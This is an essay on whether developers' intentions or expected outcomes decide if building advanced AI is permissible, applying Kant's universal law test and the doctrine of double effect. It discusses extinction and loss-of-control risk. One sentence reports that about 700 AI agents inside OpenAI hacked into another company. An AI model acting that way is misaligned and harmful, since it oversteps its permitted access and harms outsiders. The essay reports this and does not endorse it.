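# Do Intentions or Outcomes Decide Whether Developing Advanced AI Is Morally Permissible?

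## The question and the distinctions it depends on

A handful of companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Their leaders hope it will cure diseases and reduce poverty, and several have said publicly that it might cause human extinction. In a simplified case, a company trains a system that it hopes will cure diseases and believes might kill everyone. Is this morally permissible? One person might judge by the company's intention, which is good. Another might wait for the result. A third might consider only the benefits and risks that a careful person would have expected when the company decided to train the system.

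Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes having been in a similar position. He started out as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls moving into AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed up that work. He soon saw that the same technology would bring serious risks, which left him with the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Philosophers disagree about how to answer such questions, partly because "was it right?" can mean more than one thing.

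### Wrongness, credit and blame

An act is permissible if it is not morally wrong. The word describes acts rather than the people who do them, so someone can say that a company's release of a model was permissible without admiring anyone at the company.

Moral worth is the credit that an act earns for the reason from which the agent did it, and a permissible act can lack it. If a company runs an honest safety test only because a large customer insists, running the test is permissible and the company earns little credit for it. (Kant's account of this credit, which ties it to acting from duty, is the most famous one.)

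Blame is a response to the agent. An engineer who signs off a dangerous release because a colleague has faked the test results takes part in something that may well be wrong, but hardly anyone would blame her. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2008) argues in *Moral Dimensions* that blame is a response to an act's meaning, which depends on the agent's reasons, and not to its permissibility. On this view, a founder who funds a safe and useful medical model purely to humiliate a former colleague does something permissible but is still open to blame.

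To see how the answers can differ, suppose that the company trains the same system in every case, with the same safeguards and the same evidence about its dangers. Only the company's aim and the outcome vary. In the bottom row, the founders want the system so that they can seize political power.

| | Good result: the system cures diseases and harms no one | Bad result: the system causes a catastrophe |
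|---|---|---|
| **Good aim: to cure diseases** | Wrong? Disputed, because the company ran the risk. Credit? Some, for the aim. Blame? Few people would bother, though it gambled. | Wrong? Disputed, because views differ on whether the result or the earlier risk counts. Credit? Perhaps still some, for the aim. Blame? It depends on how the company treated the evidence of danger. |
| **Bad aim: to seize power** | Wrong? Disputed, because the harm that the founders wanted never came. Credit? None. Blame? On most views yes, for the aim. | Wrong? On most views yes. Credit? None. Blame? Yes. |

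Credit varies with the aim on almost any view. Wrongness is harder to place. If results decide whether the company acted wrongly, the verdict must differ between the left and right columns. If aims decide, it must differ between top and bottom. And if what counts is the benefit and risk that the company could have expected, all four cells get the same verdict, since the evidence was the same in all of them. (Whether a person's luck in the result should affect how much we blame her is a problem of its own, which philosophers call moral luck.)

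The table holds the evidence and the safeguards fixed because that is the only way to ask whether the founders' aim matters by itself. This simplifies things a little. Founders who want to seize power would probably also take different risks from founders who want to cure diseases, so in practice a bad aim tends to bring a worse expected outcome.

### What a developer aims at and what it foresees

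An intention is what an agent aims at, either as an end or as a chosen means to an end. The company in the example intends both to cure diseases and to train a very capable system as the means of curing them. A motive is the desire or concern that leads an agent to adopt an aim. Two founders can share the intention to cure a cancer with AI while one acts from grief and the other from a wish to be famous. Amodei has written about his motives as well as his aims. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later.

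A foreseen side effect is a result that an agent expects, or knows to be possible, but does not aim at. If a company expects its system to put translators out of work, and would be just as content if they kept their jobs, their unemployment is a foreseen side effect. Extinction in the opening example is one too, but the company is nearly sure that translators will lose their jobs, while it considers extinction only possible, and perhaps unlikely. A theory that covers only harms an agent is certain to cause therefore leaves out too much of the AI case, and needs an account of risk as well.

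*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, opens with an example that helps distinguish motive, intention and foreseen side effect. A taxi driver, annoyed at having to wait for an opening bridge, offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, at a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver's motive is annoyance, he intends to save time, and the possible crash is a foreseen side effect. Häggström compares this with the decision that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, faced over releasing the model GPT-5. There too the aim was benign, to give many millions of people a useful product, and the danger that an AI might take control of the world from humans was a side effect. Häggström thinks the duty of restraint is even greater in Altman's case than in the driver's. By itself, the example shows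 only that one can object strongly to what the driver proposes without supposing that he means anyone harm.

### How things turn out and what one could expect

The actual outcome of a choice is what happens after it. The expected outcome is the range of possible results, each weighted by its probability on the evidence available at the time. Suppose a company releases a model when its evidence supports a 5 percent chance of disaster, and no disaster follows. The actual outcome contains no disaster, but the expected outcome of the release still includes that 5 percent chance.

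Häggström describes a historical case in which judging an act by its actual outcome differs sharply from judging it by the evidence available at the time. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, the Manhattan Project's physicists had some doubt about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and reported that ignition was very unlikely, but in the last sentence of their report they described further work on the subject as "highly desirable". The test went ahead without igniting the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it could not have done so. Häggström's point is that those in charge did not know this. Someone who judges the test by its actual outcome has no reason to object on this ground, but judging it by the evidence available then requires asking how large the remaining doubt was and whether the reasons for going ahead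 were good enough to justify it.

Expected value makes the weighting exact. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Häggström considers a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which multiplies out to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers and decision theorists still disagree about whether it is sound to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

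"Expected" also leaves open whose expectation counts. A careless company might sincerely believe that its model is harmless when its test results suggest otherwise. The release then looks fine if we judge it by what the company believes, but not if we judge it by the evidence the company has.

### Which act, and whose

"Developing advanced AI" covers at least three kinds of act: research, which produces knowledge about how to build AI systems or make them safe; training, which produces a particular system; and release, which puts that system into other people's hands. A system can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 while running inside OpenAI. Research and training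 can also be hard to separate. Amodei argues that today's models are a rich source of insight into what can go wrong, and that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to learn much from. If he is right, some safety research depends on training the kind of system that creates the risk.

The verdict on one act can also differ from the verdict on a series of them. Suppose that each new release, by any company, carries an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving n releases is then 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Häggström uses the same 2 percent figure to argue that someone who finds the risk tolerable each time will, after a few dozen releases, have tolerated a series that humanity would probably not survive.

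Permissibility may also depend on who is acting. An individual engineer can stay or leave, and her contribution may be tiny, or may even lower the risk if she works on safety. A company chooses which systems to train and how fast. A state can set rules that bind all the companies in its territory, which no company can do alone. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination among AI companies face legal obstacles and would need government support. So it might be permissible for a company to continue, given what its competitors are doing, but wrong for the state to allow the competition to continue. Whether humanity as a whole ought to build advanced AI is a separate question. Amodei defends founding Anthropic on the grounds that the company could make the total risk lower than it would otherwise be. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether humanity should be taking the risk at all.

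These levels got mixed up in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the L.A. Times, he warned that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had employed him, were recklessly racing to build systems they could not fully control. Amodei said in a CNN interview, which ran in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, that Coxon's complaint was about the whole industry moving too fast and not about Anthropic. The complaint in the L.A. Times report is an accusation against two companies, whereas in Amodei's account it is hard to name anyone who did wrong, even if the situation as a whole is bad.

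Intentions are also easier to attribute to an engineer or a company than to humanity as a whole. An engineer has intentions in the ordinary sense, and a company has them at least in the sense that it adopts plans and goals. Humanity has no plan, and nobody decides on its behalf. The view that intentions settle permissibility is therefore easier to apply to the engineer than to humanity.

### What developers have said about the risk

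Many of the developers have said that they foresee a possible catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* of 30 May 2023 listed Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, and Amodei also signed. The statement takes no position on whether building AI is wrong, so signatories can keep building it without contradicting themselves.

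Amodei has also put numbers on the risk. In July 2023 Fortune (2023) quoted his guess that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not. An undated item on a cryptocurrency site, Cryptorank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, attributes a range of 10 to 25 percent to him. The most recent figure, in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), is a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. He has since stopped giving a single number. Asked for one on CNN in September 2026, he replied that a flat percentage makes the matter sound like a roll of the dice. He thinks the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and governments choose well, and could be higher than 10 percent if they choose badly. In his November essay he repeats this and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe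 that nobody could build AI safely. If the size of the risk depends on how a company builds AI, then building AI has no single level of risk, and the moral judgment has to be about building it in a particular way.

Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (the study of whether AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. The Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that this is his personal view, not the company's, and that he rates the risk from current models as low. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that in 2026 AI writes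 most of the code at major AI companies, and his November essay describes it as overtaking human ability "in domain after domain".

All of these figures are personal judgements. Häggström, whose own estimate is well into double digits, grants that no reliable probabilities exist for the release of new models. The figures still matter morally, because a developer who has called extinction a real possibility cannot later claim that nobody foresaw it.

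### The main answers

*Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act* (Heuer, 2015) describes two dominant views on whether an agent's intentions can make an act right or wrong. Both appear below, along with theories that have different starting points. Some of these positions are compatible with each other.

- Kantians ask whether the developer could will that everyone act on its maxim, the principle that states what it does, in which circumstances and for which end.
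- According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible where intending the same harm would be wrong.
- Judith Jarvis Thomson and Scanlon hold that the intention with which someone would do a thing is irrelevant to whether she may do it, though it can matter to how we judge her.
- Consequentialists who go by actual outcomes hold that developing advanced AI is right or wrong according to how good or bad its results turn out to be, compared with those of the alternatives.
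- Other consequentialists put expected value in place of actual results, so that the verdict depends on the probabilities at the time of the choice.
- For contractualists, developing advanced AI is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it.

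## Kant on good intentions and permissible acts

Immanuel Kant distinguished an act's moral worth from its permissibility, and he held that a kind aim alone is enough for neither. A company that builds a dangerous system to cure diseases therefore can't use Kant to defend it by pointing only to that aim, even though many people remember him as the philosopher for whom good intentions are what counts.

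### The good will and the shopkeeper

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant starts from the claim that only a good will is good "without limitation." Cleverness and self-control are good in most people, but they make a villain more dangerous. A good will keeps its full worth even when bad luck stops it from achieving anything. The popular view that Kant judges acts only by their intentions probably comes from passages like this one.

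For Kant, though, a good will takes more than meaning well. Someone who has one uses every means in her control, rather than merely wishing. A founder who hopes her system is safe, but skips tests she could have run, has only the wish. A good will is also different from a kind heart. The philosopher David Velleman explains that for Kant it is a will that does right, as opposed to one that does good. Someone who has it puts the requirements of morality before anything else she cares about.

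Kant's best-known illustration is a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. In Velleman's version, one shopkeeper gives correct change for that reason, and another would love to shortchange people but refrains solely because it is forbidden. Both treat their customers the same way, but in Kant's terms the first acts in conformity with duty and the second acts from duty, and only acting from duty has moral worth. A company that runs an honest safety test because a large customer insists is like the merchant, since it acts in conformity with duty but not from it.

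Kant's view of kindness is harder to accept. He describes a friend of humanity who helps people because he enjoys making them happy. Kant says this man deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem", and that his help has no moral worth. It gains moral worth only when grief has destroyed his sympathy for others and he still helps them because it is his duty. So if a founder works on medical AI out of compassion for the sick, her compassion gives her work no moral worth, even if we like her for it. Kant writes that the worth of an act done from duty depends on its maxim, not on what the agent hopes to achieve.

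Satne (2013), in *Reliability of motivation and the moral value of actions*, considers the explanation that compassion counts for so little in Kant's ethics because sympathy is unreliable and comes and goes with our moods. Kant's critics answer that the sense of duty comes and goes too. Satne thinks the explanation misreads Kant anyway, because it treats motives as forces that push people to act. Kant believed that an inclination moves us to act only once we have accepted it as a reason.

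She prefers the philosopher Barbara Herman's explanation that sympathy has only an accidental connection to what is right. Compassion is a response to suffering, and it doesn't go away when a way of relieving the suffering is wrong. If our founder acted only from compassion for patients, she might copy hospital records without permission to get a treatment sooner, moved by the same feeling that leads her to do honest research on other days.

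### Why a worthless act can still be permissible

None of this makes the compassionate founder's work wrong. Satne argues that Kant uses different criteria for moral worth and for permissibility. An act has no moral worth if the agent's motive leads to the right act only by accident. An act is impermissible if the agent could not will its maxim as a universal law. The merchant's charging of fixed prices has no moral worth, but it is permissible.

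Satne names Jens Timmermann and Henry Allison among the Kant scholars who think that acts merely in conformity with duty are not even permissible. She replies that it depends on the maxim, and compares two that the philanthropist might act on. The first is to help people in need whenever he feels like it. The second adds the condition that he sincerely believes he isn't doing anything wrong. Satne holds that nobody could will the first maxim as a universal law, but that the second passes this test, even though the philanthropist still helps only when he feels like it.

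She doesn't derive a contradiction from the unrestricted version, and it isn't obvious what the contradiction would be. Her evidence from Kant's texts is more convincing. It would be odd for him to recommend praising and encouraging acts he considered wrong. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals* he also treats acting from duty as meritorious, so a person who does the right thing for another reason lacks that merit but violates no duty.

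If Satne is right, whether a developer acts permissibly doesn't depend on how kind her motives are. She can act permissibly while caring only about money, or wrongly while caring deeply about the sick.

### How intention gets back in

Intention still matters to permissibility, because a maxim includes the agent's end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of a maxim as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C the circumstances and E the end. Two people who do the same thing outwardly can therefore act on different maxims. Satne calls the outward behaviour the "act" and uses "action" only for the act together with its maxim.

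Suppose a swindler gives customers the right change for a month so that they will trust him with their savings. His maxim is nothing like the merchant's, and it fails the universal law test. Satne's account of obligation avoids the silly conclusion that giving the right change is therefore wrong. On her account, an act is a duty if the maxim of omitting it fails the test. The maxim of shortchanging people fails, so the swindler owes his customers the right change whatever he is planning, and only his scheme is wrong.

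For an AI developer, the circumstances (C) in the formula may matter more than the end (E). If she knows that her system might cause a catastrophe, that risk is part of the circumstances in which she acts, even though catastrophe is not part of her end. A foreseen side effect can therefore be part of her maxim. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia's discussion of AI, Kantians care about the intentions with which people design and use AI, but they also have to take the foreseeable effects seriously.

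### The universal law test

Kant's principle is that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which follows the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls here, sets this out as a procedure:

1. State your maxim in the form given above.
2. Turn it into a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts as you propose to act.
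3. Check whether you can even conceive of acting on your maxim in such a world. If you can't, there is a contradiction in conception, and you have a perfect duty not to act on the maxim, which means that your inclinations never justify an exception.
4. If you can conceive of it, check whether you could rationally will to act on your maxim in that world. If you couldn't, there is a contradiction in the will. The duty that results is imperfect: you must adopt a certain policy, such as helping others, but you have some latitude in how and when you carry it out.

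A maxim that gets through all of this is one on which you may act.

Kant's example of a contradiction in conception is a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the practice of promising would not exist. The man cannot coherently imagine everyone acting on his plan, because the plan works only if people believe his promise.

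Kant illustrates a contradiction in the will with a comfortable man who decides never to help anyone. A world of such people could exist, but the man cannot rationally will it, because he will sometimes need help himself and a universal law of never helping would leave him without any.

John Stuart Mill thought Kant's test made sense only as a way of asking whether the results would be bad if everyone acted the same way. Kantians disagree. The entry on universalizability in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Kant wanted to derive duties without any reference to people's happiness, desires or consent. The lying borrower's maxim fails because his plan would make no sense if everyone adopted it, not because a world without loans would be unpleasant. The results do matter in the case of the man who won't help, but only because they conflict with something he is bound to will.

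### Three maxims for an AI developer

Suppose a developer acts on the maxim, "When careful testing has shown that a system's risk of serious harm is small, I will build it in order to cure diseases." If everyone in her position did the same, medicine and testing would still exist, and building tested systems would still be a way to pursue cures, so the maxim involves no contradiction in conception. It doesn't seem to involve a contradiction in the will either, because she gets ill like everyone else and has reason to want others to look for cures.

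However, small risks add up across developers just as they do across releases. If a hundred developers each build one system with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one system does so is about 9.5 percent. Nobody who wills to go on living could easily will that. So the maxim passes only if "small" means small enough for everyone in her position to run the same risk. At one in a million each, the total for a hundred developers is about 0.01 percent. When she universalises the maxim, she has to count the risks others would run on the same principle, which she could overlook if she considered only her own system.

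The next developer knows that the risk is grave. Her maxim is "When a system might well cause a catastrophe and a rival would otherwise build it first, I will build it first to keep the danger down." If we take her maxim to be about trying to be first, it involves no contradiction in conception, because we can conceive of a world in which everyone acts on it. Not everyone can be first, but not every runner can win a race either, and there is nothing wrong with entering one.

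The problem arises when the developer wills her maxim as a universal law. Under that law, every developer with a rival would build the dangerous system, and each would give the others their reason for building it. She wanted to limit the danger, but she would be willing a law that increases it. If she wanted only to win, the maxim would still have a problem, because she would have to survive to enjoy winning, and the law would put her survival at risk.

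She may answer that she isn't choosing a law for everyone, and that her rivals will build the system whatever she wills, so what matters is whether it would be better if she built it first. That is a question about outcomes. A Kantian can accept that it might be better, but denies that this is enough to make her act permissible, since the borrower could also point out correctly that one more lying promise won't destroy the practice of promising.

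A developer who hides a known risk might act on the maxim "When disclosing a risk would cost me sales, I will assure people that my system is safe, in order to make a profit." This maxim fails in conception, as the lying promise does. If every developer gave such assurances whenever disclosure would cost them sales, nobody would believe the assurances, and giving them would no longer help anyone make a profit. The maxim would also fail if he planned to keep quiet instead of lying, so long as his plan relied on buyers taking silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

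This maxim fails because it relies on deception, whatever the developer's purpose. If we replace "to make a profit" with "to pay for cancer research", the plan still needs trust that would disappear if everyone adopted it. And if the developer still seeks a profit but discloses a risk that really is small, the maxim looks as permissible as the merchant's.

The man who hides a risk, even a minor one, violates a perfect duty, while the woman who endangers everyone to beat a rival runs only into a contradiction in the will, which Kant associates with less strict duties. Both act impermissibly, but most people would think that gambling with everyone's lives is much worse, and the universal law test doesn't capture this. Kantians can turn to Kant's humanity formula, which forbids treating people merely as means and bears on whether they could consent to the risk. According to an editorial note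 in the *Groundwork*, Kant later derived nearly all of his specific ethical duties from that formula.

### Who decides what the maxim is?

The woman with the rival has a better reply than her first one. She can say that we got her maxim wrong, and that she builds only when the rival is less careful than she is, uses the best safeguards available, and would stop if the others stopped. Amodei's defence of founding Anthropic, that it could lower the total risk, is similar.

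The narrower maxim does much better. Suppose it were everyone's only reason for building. The least careful developer has no less careful rival, so he doesn't build. The next one up then has nobody to forestall, so she doesn't build either, and so on up to the most careful. Nobody builds the dangerous system, and anyone could will such a world. But if we change "when my rival is less careful" to "when I believe my rival is less careful", the race returns, because each developer probably thinks she is the careful one.

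So changing a few words in a maxim can reverse the verdict. Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, explains that every action has a vast number of true descriptions. Without a principled way to choose among them, the same action can both pass and fail any test of this kind. A developer could even add her company's address and today's date to her maxim. A law that everyone in her circumstances must follow it would then apply only to her, and would hardly ever lead to a contradiction.

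The problem strengthens an old objection. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill quotes Hegel's claim that Kant's criterion of non-contradiction is "productive of nothing", because a contradiction can arise only if there is already something to contradict. If the person applying the test can choose that starting point, she can also choose the result.

O'Neill argued in 1975 that the maxim to test is the one on which the agent actually acts, not one we choose. The company's address isn't part of a developer's maxim, since she would build the system just as readily in another building. Likewise, if she would go ahead without safeguards once they became too expensive, they were never part of her maxim.

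This deals with the cheating, but O'Neill accepts a drawback, which is that people's actual maxims may contain their mistakes and self-deceptions. A developer who has convinced herself that a grave risk is small will test the maxim of building when the risk is small, and it will pass. O'Neill concludes that Kant's theory shows "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right", though she suggests that agents should try to rid their maxims of ignorance and bias. Timmons objects that this suggestion brings the original problem back. Nobody needs to know everything about what she is doing (the developer can ignore what her neurons are doing, for example), so we need an account of which kinds of ignorance matter morally.

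In 1989 O'Neill proposed a seemingly different account, on which maxims are fundamental, fairly general intentions that guide our more specific ones. In Satne's example, someone fries onions to make a stew, makes the stew to feed her children, and feeds her children to protect them. At each level one can ask why, and the answer is a more general maxim. Similarly, a developer might train a model to keep up with competitors, and keep up with them to have a say in how the industry treats safety. On O'Neill's later view, we should look for the intention that underlies all her decisions rather than focus on the wording of any one. This makes it harder for a developer to excuse herself by describing each release separately. Timmons doubts that it solves the problem, since it isn't clear how general a maxim has to be. "Keep up with competitors" and "improve safety in the industry" are both fairly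 general, and they might well get different verdicts.

On Herman's account, much of moral judgment comes before the test. Vaccarino Bremner notes that the categorical imperative, understood as a test, can only judge a maxim that someone has already formulated, after deciding which features of the situation matter. For Herman, a competent moral agent has learned to notice these features. A reviewer of her book *Moral Literacy*, writing in *Metapsychology*, explains that she regards moral agency as a set of trained perceptions, feelings and habits of thought, which learning one master rule can't replace. Someone with this training wouldn't leave a risk to other people's lives out of her maxim. Timmons suggests that Herman's model could fairly be described as one of presumptive duties. The test would then create a presumption against deceiving people, for example, and the agent would have to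 judge whether anything in the particular case overcomes it.

I find it plausible that this is how decent people deliberate, but it won't settle many arguments about AI.

Two developers with different training may disagree about whether a rival's recklessness is a relevant circumstance or an excuse, and the test can't determine which of them is right.

Timmons's own solution is to use the humanity formula to determine which facts belong in the maxim. On his reading, these are the facts about how an action affects people as rational beings, because they make the action right or wrong. The developer's maxim must then include a grave risk to everyone's life, whether or not she thinks of that risk when she explains what she is doing. This gives a firmer answer than O'Neill's, but the answer now depends mostly on the humanity formula.

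### The sincere developer whose maxim fails

Suppose a developer sincerely wants to cure diseases, knows that her system might well kill everyone, and builds it anyway to get ahead of a rival. If her maxim fails Kant's test, she acts impermissibly, and her sincerity about the cures neither changes that nor gives her act moral worth. Kant sets aside acts already recognised as contrary to duty, even useful ones, because the question of whether they were done from duty doesn't arise.

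Kant thinks that when we break a duty, we usually don't want everyone else to break it. We want the rule to stand and make an exception for ourselves, one that seems to us "insignificant and forced upon us". A developer who wishes that every other company would slow down, but says that the race leaves her no choice, is in roughly this position, even if she is being honest.

Suppose instead that she made an honest mistake about the facts. She tested the system thoroughly and had good reason to think the risk was small, but she was wrong. On O'Neill's 1975 view, she decided rightly and could have done no more to make sure her act was permissible. Timmons would add that the act may still have been objectively wrong. He also distinguishes an honest belief that an act is right from a rational one. A developer who avoids tests that might worry her can honestly believe that her act is right, but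 her belief isn't rational.

When a maxim fails Kant's test, the agent must give up the plan but may still pursue its end. The developer who wanted to beat her rival can still try to cure diseases, for instance with systems whose risks she has shown to be small, and she could will that her rival do the same.

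## Double effect: the view that intending harm makes an act wrong

For Kant, a developer's intention matters because her end is part of her maxim. The doctrine of double effect gives intention a more direct role. It holds that it can be wrong to intend a harm that one could permissibly cause as a side effect. If the doctrine is true, two companies could build the same system with the same risks, and one might act wrongly, because it intends harm, while the other acts permissibly.

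### From self-defence to Hiroshima

The doctrine goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. His article on self-defence, CCEL's English version of which is titled *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, begins with the point that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who fights off an attacker may save his own life and also kill the attacker. Aquinas thinks this can be lawful if the defender intends only to save himself, because "moral acts take their species according to what is intended", meaning that the intention determines what kind of act it is. But a good intention isn't enough. A man who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, and in the next article Aquinas adds that someone who causes a death by going about lawful business without due care can be guilty of murder.

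When Oxford University was about to give Harry Truman an honorary degree in 1956, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed it in *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956). She argued that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Truman had ordered, were murder because they killed innocent people as a means to ending the war. She granted that the bombings had probably saved a huge number of lives, given that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender, but she didn't think this excused them. But she held that attacking munitions factories and dockyards as carefully as possible is not necessarily murder, even if it is statistically certain to kill some innocent people. Attackers who are careless about whom they might kill can lose this defence, because "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder".

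Two years later, in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe attacked the view that we are as responsible for what we foresee as for what we intend, which she attributed to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. She imagines a man who supports a child and must choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, where he can't support it. On Sidgwick's view, if he goes to prison he is as responsible for the child's loss as if he had deliberately cut off the money. So he has to weigh one wrong against the other, and may well decide to do the disgraceful thing. Anscombe thinks that once he reasons like this, only expected consequences will matter to him, and he can excuse himself from the results of almost anything by showing that he didn't foresee them.

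She gave a starker case in her 1961 essay "War and Murder", which Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect* quotes at length. Suppose an innocent person will die unless you do something wicked. If you are as answerable for the results you foresee as for your own acts, you murder him by refusing, and no prohibition can be absolute. This is a good argument for anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions, but it doesn't quite show that intention is what matters. Perhaps you are innocent when you refuse because you only let the victim die. A better test of the doctrine would compare two people who both kill.

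### The two bombers

The standard example compares two bombers. A terror bomber attacks a city to kill civilians, because their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians. Many people think only the tactical bomber may go ahead, even if the deaths are equally certain. The tactical bomber would still achieve his aim if every civilian somehow survived, but the terror bomber would not.

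The victims die in either case, but the philosopher Warren Quinn argued that the terror bomber wrongs them in a further way by using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that Quinn distinguished between harming people by deliberately involving them in something that serves one's purpose, which he called direct agency, and harming people whom one's plan doesn't involve in this way. The terror bomber kills civilians because their deaths serve his purpose, while the tactical bomber's plan doesn't depend on involving the civilians near the factory he bombs. Quinn thought that direct agency requires a larger benefit to justify it, but not that it is always wrong.

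Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, reaches a similar view from Kant's humanity formula. He holds that we treat people merely as means when we pursue our purposes by treating them in ways they could not rationally consent to. People with plans for the future can't rationally consent to being killed, since they have to be alive to carry them out. The tactical bomber's victims couldn't rationally consent either, but Hughes would say the bomber doesn't treat them merely as means, because their deaths don't help him achieve his purposes. The bomber may still wrong them in a different way, by not taking their interests seriously enough.

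A third defence comes from natural law theory, which bases morality on basic human goods such as life and knowledge. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that when we choose something, even as a regrettable means, we set our will on it and shape our character around it, which we don't do with a result we merely accept. She also points out that nobody can avoid causing unintended harm. If she stays in to work on her paper, for example, she does some harm to the friendships she could have kept up over dinner. An absolute ban on harming basic goods can therefore cover only intended harm. This second argument shows why we can't forbid all side effects, but she needs the first to explain why a merely foreseen death should be easier to justify than an intended one.

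Thomson and Scanlon think defenders of the doctrine confuse judging the bombing with judging the bomber. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, replies that whether an act is permissible depends partly on what makes it the act it is, including the agent's intention.

### The four conditions

Even defenders of double effect don't believe that we may cause any harm we like so long as we don't intend it. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones can't defend herself by saying that she only meant to stop the pain. Two traditional Catholic statements of the doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, set four conditions for an act with a good and a bad effect:

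1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent does not aim at the harm as an end.
3. The harm is not the means by which the agent brings about the good.
4. The good is proportionate to the harm, so that there is a serious enough reason to accept the harm.

The doctor fails the last of these conditions, and the terror bomber fails the third. In the Catholic tradition, nothing can justify intentionally killing an innocent person. Secular defenders often hold only that such killing is harder to justify than causing the same death as a side effect. On the secular version, an enormous benefit might therefore justify even an intended harm.

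### Risks as well as certain harms

To apply to AI, the doctrine must also cover risks. The bombers' case doesn't show whether it does, because the bombers know that people will die.

The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Principle of Double Effect* discusses a life-saving medicine that will cause fatal allergic reactions in a very small number of the millions who take it. Selling it may be justifiable, because the seller doesn't intend these deaths and the medicine saves many lives. The same risk might be far less acceptable in an acne treatment. Each patient who takes the medicine runs a tiny risk, but someone will almost certainly die. With the risk of extinction, probably nobody dies, but everybody might. The four conditions can account for this difference, since Catholic writers treat the certainty of a harm as one factor in proportionality.

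Hughes argues that people can intend risks as well as harms, although this is less obvious, and compares two polluters. A factory's managers know that their pollution endangers people's health, but the danger doesn't help the business. A medical researcher releases a very low dose of a toxin into the water supply to find out how it affects disease rates. She may hope that the dose is harmless, and may even want to prove it. But she can't do the study without exposing people, so she intends the risk, and Hughes thinks this makes the risk harder to justify.

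Hughes's main interest is in hazard pay. In his example, a couple drive to a mountain cabin in a storm, and the danger is only a nuisance to them. Then they realize they forgot the truffles, and pay a courier fifty percent extra to bring some up the same road. The courier could earn the normal rate on safer routes, so the extra money is his only reason to come. Hughes concludes that the courier takes the risk as a means to the money, and that it is normally wrong to offer someone a job on these terms. A courier who brings supplies to a clinic for the same extra pay, however, might be doing it to help the patients. The truffle courier is a less convincing example than the researcher, who needs people to drink the water, because the courier would lose nothing if the road turned out to be safe after they had agreed on the price.

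Her case has an awkward implication for AI. Suppose a company releases a barely tested model to millions of people to find out what goes wrong. The company may hope that nothing will, but it gets its data by exposing people to the danger. By Hughes's reasoning, it intends the risk and needs a better justification than a company that releases the same model to make money. The first company's aim of learning about safety may not excuse it, since most people would be more disturbed by the researcher than by the factory, although she too is trying to learn something useful. The company could avoid the problem by learning what it can from isolated tests or from volunteers who know the dangers.

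Some developers say that they take a risk in order to prevent a greater one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient because it lowers his risk of death. According to the entry, she therefore intends to impose a risk on him, and double effect can't explain why she may do so. But her means seems to be the operation and not its danger, since she would gladly switch to a safer operation that worked as well. The same is true of a developer who would switch to a safer system if it did the same job. However, the patient will die without the operation and can agree to it, so the surgeon has a justification that the developer may not have.

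### A company that wants cures

We can apply the four conditions to a company that trains a system in order to cure diseases and believes that the system might kill everyone.

Training a computer system is not wrong in itself. The company could still fail this condition by doing something else wrong, such as lying to regulators about its test results.

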